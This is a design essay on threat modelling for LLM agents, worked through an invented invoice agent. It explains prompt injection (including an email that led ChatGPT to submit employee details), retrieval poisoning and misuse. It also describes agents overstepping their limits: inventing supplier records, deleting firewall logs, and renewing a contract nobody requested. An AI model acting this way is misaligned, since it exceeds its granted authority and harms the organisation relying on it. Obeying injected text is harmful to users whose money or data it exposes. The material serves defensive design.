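# Threat modelling as an input to the design of AI systems

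## Why threats have to be considered before an AI system is designed

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling in *What is threat modeling?* as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. The representation is usually a drawing, and the result is a list of threats with a decision about each. Microsoft has had written methods for this since 1999. Systems that use a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives) need threat modelling earlier, before anyone has chosen the model, connected the data or granted permissions. This is because the models have a weakness that nobody has yet found a way to remove.

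### The four questions and where they came from

The Manifesto's authors put four questions at the centre of the work:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends this wording against the common variants. Many versions, including Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, open with "What are you building?" Shostack dislikes "building" because it leads a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change, instead of the part it is about to make. For a system that nobody has started, the two wordings mean much the same thing.

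A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or passing it to someone else, and sometimes the right answer is to drop the feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. Securing the pictures is a heavy burden and the company never uses them again, so the team decides not to collect them.

The best-known checklist for the second question is older than the questions. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, told Microsoft's product teams to look for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

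| Category | What the attacker achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes as another user or system | Forging an email |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Altering the amount in a payment request on its way |
| Repudiation | Acts, and can later deny it | Deleting a file where no log records who did so |
| Information disclosure | Sees data meant for others | Reading a file without access rights |
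| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Flooding a server with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | Becoming an administrator |

People still confuse threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A *threat* is anything, malicious or not, that could have a bad effect on the system. A *vulnerability* is the flaw that lets it happen, and an *attack* is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

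Shostack recounts in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the memo appeared in an internal journal and that the public could not read it for more than a decade. Inside Microsoft it grew into a routine. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a method for non-experts in which a team draws the system and then goes through the six categories for each element of the drawing. The four questions took roughly their present form in Shostack's 2014 textbook. According to the vendor Security Compass, the Manifesto followed in 2020 and changed "a good job" to "a good enough job" for the sake of newcomers to the practice.

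### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Teams usually draw the system as a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's version shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes (software that transforms or routes data), data stores, and the flows of data between them. They mark trust boundaries on the diagram wherever data or requests pass between parties with different authority. The standard example is the boundary between the internet and a company's own network.

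The *invoice agent* is an invented example. A company wants software that reads suppliers' emails, looks up contract terms and payment rules in an internal knowledge base, and prepares payments for the accounts department. The external entities are the suppliers, the accounts clerks and the bank. The data stores are the mailbox, the knowledge base and the supplier register, which holds each supplier's bank account details. One trust boundary separates the mailbox from everything else, because anyone can send an email. Another runs through the knowledge base if, for example, suppliers can upload their own product sheets.

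Microsoft's rule is that every flow across a trust boundary needs authentication, authorisation and validation. Validation is manageable for ordinary software, which can check that a date field contains a date and that an amount is a positive number. No comparable check can establish that a paragraph of English contains nothing a language model will act on, and this gap is serious because of the way agents handle text.

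### How an agent works

An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, for a user. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it, which developers call the *harness*, does the rest. The harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, and runs the model on it. If the output contains a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to do something such as read a mailbox or schedule a payment, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer without a tool call.

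In the invoice agent, the context starts with the company's standing instructions and a clerk's request to process the day's invoices. The model first outputs a call that fetches new mail, and the harness adds the emails to the context. The model then outputs a search of the knowledge base. In this step, called *retrieval*, software looks for relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the context so that the model can answer from them. By the time the model outputs a third call, to prepare a payment, the context holds the company's instructions, the clerk's request, a stranger's email and an extract from a contract, one after another.

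*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of how agents leak data, treats the component that assembles the context as the trust boundary. That component combines high-privilege instructions and low-privilege outside content into a single flat sequence, so any difference in authority shown in a system diagram is lost before the model processes the sequence.

### Three classes of threat

*Prompt injection* is text in the context that makes the model act against the wishes of those it works for. It is direct when a user types it in, and indirect when it arrives in content the system reads. Indirect injection is more troubling for a designer because the attacker needs no account or access. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send files out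 of the organisation. The text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT. It reads like a dull message about a corporate restructuring, but mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing.

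*Retrieval poisoning* means placing or altering documents in a store so that retrieval fetches them and they mislead the model. It differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a developer uses to train the model. Training-data poisoning alters the model's parameters before the customer sees the model, whereas retrieval poisoning leaves the model unchanged, and whoever runs the store can remove the document if they find it. A poisoned document may contain an injection, but it can do harm without one. For example, a page in the invoice agent's knowledge base could give a false bank account for a real supplier. Even a perfect defence against injected instructions would let this page through, because it contains no instructions.

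The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six security agencies from five countries and published in May 2026, defines data poisoning only as an attack on training data. It also recommends retrieval as a remedy for answers the model makes up, so a team working from its list of threats alone could easily treat the retrieval store as safe.

*Agent misuse* is harm done through permissions the agent legitimately holds. A hijacker or a user who exceeds their own rights can cause it. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider's do not. Misuse can also happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an agent told to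 maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts.

The classes overlap in practice. If a supplier's email contains an injection that makes the invoice agent pay a thief, the attacker has used injection to misuse the payment permission. A team that records this only as injection will tend to look for defences against injection and overlook defences against the misuse.

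### Why prompt injection has no fix like the one for SQL injection

Security engineers who meet prompt injection for the first time often take it for a form of SQL injection. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types in a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The website pastes that text into a query, and the database carries it out. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is misleading and even dangerous.

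SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people open) and buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory so that the machine runs the extra data) all happen because a system treats data as instructions. Recruitment software that follows instructions in a CV seems to make the same mistake.

Second, he argues that the older problems can be fixed at the root because data and instructions are distinct in those systems. A database engine executes instructions and stores data. With a *parameterised query*, the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The engine cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

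Inside a language model, this difference does not exist. The model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and the company's instructions and the stranger's email are both tokens.

Current defences add a distinction between instructions and data to models that don't have one built in. Developers mark outside text as data, run detectors over incoming content, and train models to prioritise instructions from the right source. Each of these makes an attack less likely to work, but none enforces the separation as a parameterised query does.

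He therefore concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that designers should work to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The step from the third point to the fourth is the most open to question. A model has no built-in line between data and instructions, but that does not prove that training could never make it behave as if it had one, reliably enough for most purposes. David C does not claim a proof, writing only that injection "may never" be fully mitigated and that there is "a good chance" it won't be. OpenAI, which has strong commercial reasons to be hopeful, takes a similar view. In December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likened it to scams. According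 to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, which considers the comparison with scams misleading, OpenAI still expects to reduce the real-world risk considerably through a cycle of finding attacks and patching quickly. By March 2026 OpenAI also expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee. That may prove correct, but a company designing an invoice agent now has to choose from the models on sale now, and none of them is guaranteed to resist injection.

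The argument also covers only the model, and a system has other parts. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a design that restores the separation outside the model, using ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from and enforce rules on it when the system acts.

### The confused deputy

The phrase David C adapts comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing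 file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it was acting for the user. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the company would give it another for the statistics file. The compiler could not write to the billing file on the user's behalf because the user would have no capability for that file to give it.

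Hardy also asks when the code became wrong. He answers that it was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the permission, although no one had changed a line of the part that misbehaved. The same applies to agents. A model that summarises supplier emails is fairly harmless, but it becomes dangerous, with the same instructions, once someone connects it to the payment system. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article from the STRIDE years, makes the general point that threats often appear only when people join systems that were sound on their own.

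The invoice agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it holds the company's authority to prepare payments and acts on text from people who lack that authority. The compiler was easier to secure because it opened each file at a definite place in its code, where an engineer could attach the right authority. A model's output depends on its whole context at once, and there is no place inside the model to record that a particular payment is based on what the supplier said rather than what the clerk said.

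The harness can keep a crude record of this kind, though. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier is entitled to submit an invoice but not to schedule a payment, so the model shouldn't be able to schedule one while it has a supplier's email in its context.

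### If attacks will sometimes work, impact is what a designer controls

If each malicious email independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, a hundred emails give the attacker a 63% chance and five hundred give more than 99%. Even if a better filter cuts *p* to 0.1%, five hundred emails still give a 39% chance. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one email will stop its copies, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who sees a failure will reword the email, which raises them. Because emails cost almost nothing to send, a better filter mostly delays a successful attack.

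Multiplying likelihood by impact, the traditional way of ranking risks, can mislead when a product is widely used. Microsoft's security team, in its writing on AI threat modelling, points out that a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. The team would use impact to decide which threats get attention, and likelihood only to decide the kind of response.

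The impact of an injection depends on the agent's architecture and permissions. David C puts its upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little in an agent with a few narrow permissions could expose data or change systems in one that can reach the whole file system and stored passwords. OpenAI compares agents to customer-service staff. Companies expect some customers to talk staff into refunds they don't deserve, so the payment software limits how much any customer can get. Such a limit is a *deterministic control*, a rule that ordinary software enforces and that the model's output cannot override. Filters and model training are *probabilistic controls*, which make an attack less likely to work.

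The Forum concedes that narrow permissions make an agent less useful. An invoice agent that cannot make payments, for example, leaves that work to the clerks. How much of the work to keep is a business decision, and it is much easier to make before the company has promised the clerks that they won't have to do it.

### Reviewing a finished design and choosing the parts

Kohnfelder and Garg wanted product teams to use STRIDE in the design phase, but they also wrote that teams identify threats from the product's design, so some design has to exist first. In practice, this often turns threat modelling into a review after the architects have finished, in which security staff look for vulnerabilities and everyone argues about which ones to fix.

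The invoice agent might reach such a review after a successful demonstration, when the company has already signed the contract for the payment software. One model reads the mailbox, searches the knowledge base and calls the payment tool, which accepts any bank account number. The reviewers notice that an email could carry an injection with a thief's account number. They can ask for a filter on incoming mail, stricter instructions for the model, better logs, and perhaps a clerk's approval before each payment. The first two are probabilistic controls, the logs help only after the money has gone, and the approval step depends on a busy clerk noticing that the account number is wrong.

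If the team asks the second question when it has only a sentence of purpose and a sketch with trust boundaries, it can already identify the threat that a stranger writes an email and the system sends the stranger money. The part that reads emails doesn't need to be able to make payments. It can fill in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software then takes the bank account from the supplier register, which no email can alter, and checks the amount against the purchase order. A successful prompt injection can still queue a wrong amount for a real supplier, up to the value of the order, but it cannot send money to a stranger. The decision also changes what the company buys, because it now needs payment software that accepts a supplier number instead of an account number. Few reviewers of a finished system would think to ask for that.

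A reviewer could recommend the same split later, but it would be harder to make by then. Shostack argues that late discovery leaves a team with fewer choices and more disagreements about priority, and Microsoft's trainers say that early mitigations are cheaper and more effective. Both are practitioners' judgements, and Shostack supports his with comparisons to cutting wood and pouring concrete, not with measurements. Agents give an extra reason to believe them, because when the control that works is withholding a permission, a finished product that relies on that permission has to be redesigned to work without it.

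Threats to an AI system can be modelled before it exists, because its purpose alone already fixes who supplies the data, which actions the company wants and who could profit from a wrong one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) sets out a method for this early stage. It treats the model as one component among several and uses attack-defence trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the steps that would reach it and the defences against each step. Shostack warns that some practitioners worry so much about threats that appear only in the whole that they study ever larger systems, over which their team has less and less influence. An early threat model should therefore cover what the team can still decide.

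Official guidance has been inconsistent about when threat modelling should happen. In 2023 the US and UK cyber agencies and their partners in 17 other countries placed it under secure design, next to the choice of model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) summarises. Guidance from six agencies in May 2026 tells practitioners to understand threats and build mitigations into the design before development starts, yet it puts the heading "Threat modelling" under deployment and lists the activity again under development in an appendix. The deployment heading makes sense if it is meant for companies that buy a finished agent, since that chapter is addressed mainly to vendors and operators. Such a company can model threats only when it decides what to connect the agent to, which is its design stage. But a company that assembles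 its own agent and follows the headings in order would reach threat modelling after it had chosen its tools.

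## Mapping the system and listing its threats

A team can map an AI system before choosing any products. It starts from the task, records every text, action, data store and party involved, and traces how a stranger's words could lead to a harmful action. The invoice agent is the example throughout, and all figures about it are illustrative.

### Stating the task without naming products

The company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month by email, about 190 per working day. It wants to pay every valid invoice from an approved supplier, in the amount owed, by the due date. This statement of the goal doesn't name a product because products come with permissions. A team that begins with "connect an assistant to our mail system" may end up with an assistant that can send mail when the task only requires reading it.

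The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a process that has little value. A web form with boxes for the invoice number and the amount would spare the company most of the free text. Suppose that too many suppliers refuse to use one, so the company sketches an agent with one model and five tools:

- read mail
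- search the knowledge base of contracts and payment policies
- edit supplier records, including bank details
- schedule payments
- send mail

The sketch already includes a safeguard, a payment tool that accepts only a supplier number and pays the account listed in the supplier register. The tool for editing supplier records is harder to justify because the task doesn't require it. It was included because suppliers sometimes write to say they have changed banks, and someone thought the agent might as well update their records.

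### Recording who can write to each source

The inventory covers actions, stores, parties and sources of text. The actions are the five tools. The stores that keep data between sessions are the mailbox, the knowledge base, the supplier register, the payment queue and the logs. The parties are the suppliers, the clerks, the company's lawyers, the bank, the makers of the model and the tools, and anyone with an email address.

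Sources of text take the longest to list because some are easy to forget. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a practitioner's account of his own method, Schneider (2026) counts emails, retrieved passages and tool responses as entry points, along with the tool descriptions the model reads when choosing a tool.

| Source of text | Who can write to it directly |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's developers |
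| A clerk's request | Any clerk with a login |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address |
| Payment policies in the knowledge base | Finance staff |
| Contracts in the knowledge base | The company's lawyers and the supplier's lawyers |
| Supplier register | Accounts clerks |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever makes or runs the tool |

Teams tend to get the row for contracts wrong. The other side drafted part of every contract in the store, yet teams assume that internal documents are safe because staff look after them. Schneider also considers a trusted employee who uploads a poisoned document, and he would assign different levels of trust even to internal sources.

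Direct access is only part of the answer, because the agent writes to stores too. The team can work out the rest mechanically:

1. For each source and store, list everyone who can write to it directly.
2. For each store that the agent can change through a tool, add everyone who can write to anything in the agent's context.
3. Repeat step 2 until no list grows.

For the invoice agent, step 2 adds "anyone with an email address" to the writers of the supplier register. This defeats the payment tool's safeguard, which assumed that no email could change the register. The repetition matters when one store feeds another. If the agent could also file summaries in the knowledge base, strangers could write there too, and their text would reach any other agent that searches it, even one that has no access to email.

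The procedure overstates the danger, since it assumes that every injection works. That is acceptable in a map, which should show what is possible.

### Drawing the boundaries and tracing the paths

Invoices must cross the trust boundary around the mailbox all day, and nothing inside the context separates them from the company's instructions. The team should therefore draw the whole context as one zone and give it only the authority of its least trusted writer, in this case a stranger. Edits to the register, payments and outgoing mail are tool calls that leave this zone and use the company's authority. Ordinary software can enforce a rule at each of these crossings.

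The next step is to check whether a route connects each source that an outsider can write to with each of these consequential actions. Schneider traces routes through five zones: input, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. In each zone he asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails. He starts from an "evil user story" in the form "As a [persona], I want to [goal], so that [impact]". He writes that a story nobody can attach a persona to is "usually not a threat, just a ...". He counts every agent as a possible persona, whether an attacker hijacks it or it goes wrong without one.

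For the invoice agent, the exercise yields at least these paths:

| Threat class | Path | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A stranger emails a false notice of new bank details; the agent edits the register; the supplier's next genuine invoice pays the thief | Weeks later |
| Prompt injection | A stranger's attachment makes the agent search the contracts and email a competitor's prices to an outside address | Same session |
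| Prompt injection | The maker of the mail tool changes its description so that the agent copies every outgoing message to another address | From the next session on |
| Retrieval poisoning | A supplier slips a clause into a contract annex saying its invoices need no purchase order; the agent retrieves it and schedules inflated payments | Until someone removes the annex |
| Agent misuse by a user | A clerk with no right to edit supplier records asks the agent to do it | Same session or later |
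| Agent misuse without an attacker | A manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday; it creates missing supplier records so that unmatched invoices can go through | Same session |

The first three rows need different defences, though a risk register often combines them in one line, "prompt injection". Schneider regards such an entry as only a starting point, because an injection can spread through planning, tool choice, memory and messages between agents. Removing the register tool stops the bank-details path, and a fixed list of permitted recipients limits the leak of prices. A filter on incoming mail, the natural response to the single entry, does nothing about the altered tool description, which never passes through the mailbox.

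The price leak is possible only in a session that can read private data, takes in text from outsiders, and can send information out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Schneider checks every type of session for it. The invoice agent has all three whenever it processes an invoice, because it can read contracts, receives strangers' emails, and can send mail.

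The timing column is there because existing classifications treat attacks as single events, a gap that Chu (2026) identifies in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long the attack takes. Only 9 of the 144 resulting entries dealt with slow attacks on the outer layers, meaning cooperation between agents, the market for tools, and governance. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that carry over from one session to another. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap matters for the bank-details path because a test that ends when the agent has answered the email would miss the theft.

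The six agencies describe a similar path in a fictional procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. A map that omitted tool makers from its list of parties would not show where this path starts.

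### Drawing one path as an attack-defence tree

An attack tree shows the alternatives open to an attacker, which a table row hides. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* divides each path into *preconditions*, which give the attacker a foothold, and *execution*, the attack that the foothold makes possible. It records the impact once, at the goal. Steps can be alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one (OR); requirements that must all be met (AND); or requirements that must be met in a fixed order (sequential AND). Defences attach to the steps they make harder.

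The bank-details path then looks like this, with possible defences in square brackets:

```
GOAL: a thief receives money owed to a real supplier
In this order:
 1. False bank details reach the context (any one of these)
    - a stranger emails a notice of the change
        [compare the sender's address with the register]
    - a thief writes from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox
        [no check on the sender helps]
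    - someone places a false page in the knowledge base
        [a second person reviews new pages]
 2. The agent writes the new account into the register
        [withhold the tool; a clerk phones the supplier]
 3. A genuine invoice arrives and the agent schedules payment
        [hold the first payment to any new account]
```

An attacker can get in at step 1 in three ways, and each needs its own defence. All three routes then pass through steps 2 and 3, so one strong control at either step covers them all. The drawing is mainly useful for finding these shared steps, called *choke points*.

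The researchers applied the method to an invented but typical healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside services such as translators. They first reviewed every element of the system using STRIDE and sorted the threats into ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on the model, and attacks through prompts or context. From these they built three trees, each for a different attacker goal: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to them.

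To compare defences they needed a number for how easy a path is. They took it from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors stand for how remotely the attacker can work (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something (user interaction). The highest possible value is 3.89. A path takes the score of its easiest step if the steps are alternatives, and of its hardest if the attacker needs all of them.

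Their prompt-injection path has five alternative preconditions: a hijacked user account, a hijacked user's computer, a malicious user, a stolen key, and interception of the web session. The results were:

| Defences | Ease of the path (E) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.89 |
| Guardrails on the prompt only | 2.22 |
| Controls on all five preconditions | 1.62 |
| Both, plus human approval | 1.62 |

Controlling only one precondition achieved little because the attacker could use another. Human approval didn't improve on the score for hardened preconditions, but the researchers still recommend it for high-impact clinical actions.

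Without running any attacks, the researchers scored each step by finding a similar published vulnerability, and used their own judgement to estimate how much each control would change a factor. Before any defence, many branches had the same overall severity, about 7.5 out of 10. The researchers treat the numbers mainly as a way to compare defences on one path.

The order of the results would not carry over to the invoice agent. In the healthcare tree, the attacker first has to take over part of the channel that delivers prompts, but anyone can send the invoice agent an email. No control makes that harder, so hardening accounts and computers won't keep strangers out. The scoring rules would not reflect this, because they rate the injection as harder when at least half of the preconditions are complex, even though the attacker needs only the easiest. If a team added "send an email" as a sixth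 precondition and hardened the other five, the path's score would still fall to 2.22, although the hardening would not make a stranger's email any less effective.

The method also models each defence as making a step harder, but at the design stage a team can remove step 2 altogether by withholding the register tool.

### Choosing a threat list to start from

Most teams start with a published list of threats, because a team working from memory will miss attack paths it has never heard of. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes separate top-ten lists of risks for applications built on language models and for agentic applications. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, which divides an agent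 system into seven layers. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an "A" to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. The six agencies sort risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

| List | What it adds to STRIDE | What it leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model applications | Named entries for prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks through the model | Many ordinary threats, such as insiders and missing logs |
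| OWASP, agentic applications | Goal hijack, tool misuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures, rogue agents | Working out how these combine in its own system |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques of attackers against AI systems | Some attacks specific to agents, according to the six agencies |
| MAESTRO | A check that no layer, from the model to the market for agents, has been left out | The route an attack takes through its own design |
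| ASTRIDE, by Bandara and colleagues | One category for prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning | Separating threats that need different defences |
| Five categories of the six agencies | Harm with no attacker, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause | Poisoned retrieval stores, which its definition of data poisoning omits |

Harm without an attacker is the most important addition, because STRIDE's categories all describe what an attacker achieves. For example, an agent that invents supplier records to meet a deadline fits none of them well.

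For most other threats, the lists serve more as reminders than as sources of new kinds of harm. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used STRIDE to model threats to an agent that assists a user. One threat was an email with a hidden instruction that makes the agent run malicious code. They filed it under tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, so STRIDE's categories covered it once somebody knew to look for it. They also matched each threat to OWASP's language-model list where they could. Five of the eleven threats had no match: a forged server, an insider, missing logs, reverse engineering of the app, and attacks on speech recognition. A team that replaced STRIDE with that list would risk missing those five.

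Bandara and colleagues ran an experiment with ASTRIDE, their extended list. They trained models to find threats in system diagrams, using about 1,200 machine-made examples with the threats labelled. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a test diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. This shows that training helps a model name the threats it was trained on, but not that using ASTRIDE reveals more threats than using STRIDE, because they didn't compare the two and reported no accuracy figures. They also saw signs that the models had learned the training examples too closely.

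The argument that STRIDE misses attacks on agents depends largely on applying it to one element at a time. Schneider does this for an office assistant like Microsoft Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak email. The mailbox checks who has access, the retrieval step filters its inputs, access controls protect the model, and the tools have permission checks. Every component passes, but the attack still works because each step is something the system is meant to do. Schneider adds that the same six categories do expose the attack if the team applies them to the whole path. His evidence is one worked example and his experience of reviewing such systems, but the healthcare researchers took a similar approach when they joined their STRIDE threats into paths.

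The six agencies agree that analysing components one at a time is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding dangers in how the parts of a system control one another. They say it also works on notional systems, so a team can use it before building anything. A team that finds it too much work can get part of the benefit by applying STRIDE to each row of its table of paths, then using OWASP's agentic list to find missing rows.

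### How design choices change the threats

Which threats on a published list apply to a particular system depends on decisions the team has yet to make. Moia and colleagues identify seven such decisions: where the training data comes from, where the system runs, which software libraries it uses, whether users share a model, where prompts come from, what the model can access, and whether it keeps learning from use. They applied STRIDE to four example systems and found that changing a setting could make a threat more or less severe, or in some cases remove it.

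What an attacker needs depends on where the system runs. If the model runs on a user's own device, the attacker has to get hold of the device or persuade the user to install malware. If it runs on a server that anyone can reach, the attacker only needs the address. Using a cloud server also makes the provider's staff possible insiders, though Moia and colleagues note that the insider threat has the same CVSS severity either way.

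The threats to a system depend partly on where its prompts come from. The user of a chatbot controls everything the model receives, so the main danger is a user who attacks it directly. An agent that reads email or web pages is open to indirect injection, and if it can run commands, an attacker may use an injection to take over the machine. Blocking outside content does not end the risk, because users can copy text with hidden instructions from a malicious website and paste it into the chat.

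These findings come from reasoning about published attacks, not from tests on working systems. The four examples also differ in several choices at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice.

A team can redraw the map for each design option. Removing the invoice agent's register tool closes the bank-details path, leaving the older fraud in which a thief persuades a clerk to change the account. If the company instead let the agent learn from clerks' corrections, the map would gain a data store that lasts between sessions, and a clerk fooled by a forged email could teach the agent to accept later forgeries.

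## Turning threats into design requirements

To build or buy anything from a list of paths, the team has to turn each path into a *design requirement*, a testable statement of what the system must make impossible, limit or record because of that threat.

### From a path to a requirement

A usable requirement constrains something other than the model. "The model is never the control," write Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. For the path in which a stranger's email changes a supplier's bank details, a usable requirement is "No output of the model can change a supplier's bank details". An engineer can meet it by withholding a tool, and a tester can check that the tool is gone. Most people would start with something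 like "the agent must not follow instructions in emails", but no model on sale can guarantee that, and no number of tests could prove that one does.

This wording also attaches the requirement to the harm instead of the injection. Microsoft (2025) assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that these don't affect customers' security. All text in a context is there to influence the output, so Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it leads to something like stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. The design therefore doesn't need a requirement against emails that make the invoice agent write a rude summary.

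To find the right step on a path, a team can use a measure from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In the first sketch of the invoice agent, this is the theft of a supplier's next payment. Removing the agent's tool for editing the register reduces this to a wrong payment amount for a real supplier.

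The team keeps one record for each requirement. For the bank-details path it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Prompt injection: a thief redirects a supplier's payments |
| Path | Stranger's email → context → register tool → next genuine invoice |
| Requirement | No output of the model can change a supplier's bank details |
| Design decision it forces | The agent gets no tool that writes to the register; the payment software accepts a supplier number only |
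| Test | A script with the agent's credentials attempts every call they allow; no bank detail changes |
| Owner | Head of accounts |

The test leaves out the model. An injection can do no more than an attacker with direct access to the tools, so the tester takes the attacker's place and uses the tools directly. A pass still holds if the company switches to any other model.

OpenAI recommends naming an accountable owner for each consequential effect and writing down what triggers a new review, such as a new tool or data source. The owner here is the head of accounts, because that department would lose the money and its clerks will have to keep changing bank details by hand. An engineer who owned the requirement might restore the tool if the clerks complained.

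The other paths on the map lead to records like these, with the paths left out for space:

| Threat | Requirement | Design decision it forces | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attachment makes the agent leak a competitor's prices | A session can read one supplier's contracts and write only to that supplier's address on file | Software filters the search by supplier before any text reaches the model | Search for supplier B's prices in a session about supplier A | IT security |
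| A tool maker alters a description | The harness loads only tool versions an employee has approved | The company buys tools it can fix at a version | Change one word in a test copy | Engineering lead |
| A contract annex waives purchase orders | No payment goes out without a matching order | The payment software does the matching | Plant such an annex and submit an invoice with no order | Head of accounts |
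| A clerk exceeds their rights | A tool call succeeds only if the clerk could do the same without the agent | Each call carries the clerk's identity | Repeat a forbidden request through the agent | IT security |
| The agent invents supplier records | Only purchasing staff can create a supplier | The agent gets no tool for it | A script attempts it | Head of purchasing |

An example in OpenAI's guide shows that the purchase-order rule is useful even when nobody attacks. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can keep being processed. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule that every payment needs an order opened by an employee would stop the renewal, while a spending limit would not.

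### Three rules for screening a sketch

Writing records takes time, and a team comparing four sketches on a whiteboard needs something quicker.

The best-known rule is to reject any design that gives one agent the whole "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts the alternative of adding a product to detect attacks. Such products often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

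The trifecta covers only data theft, a limit Willison acknowledges. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

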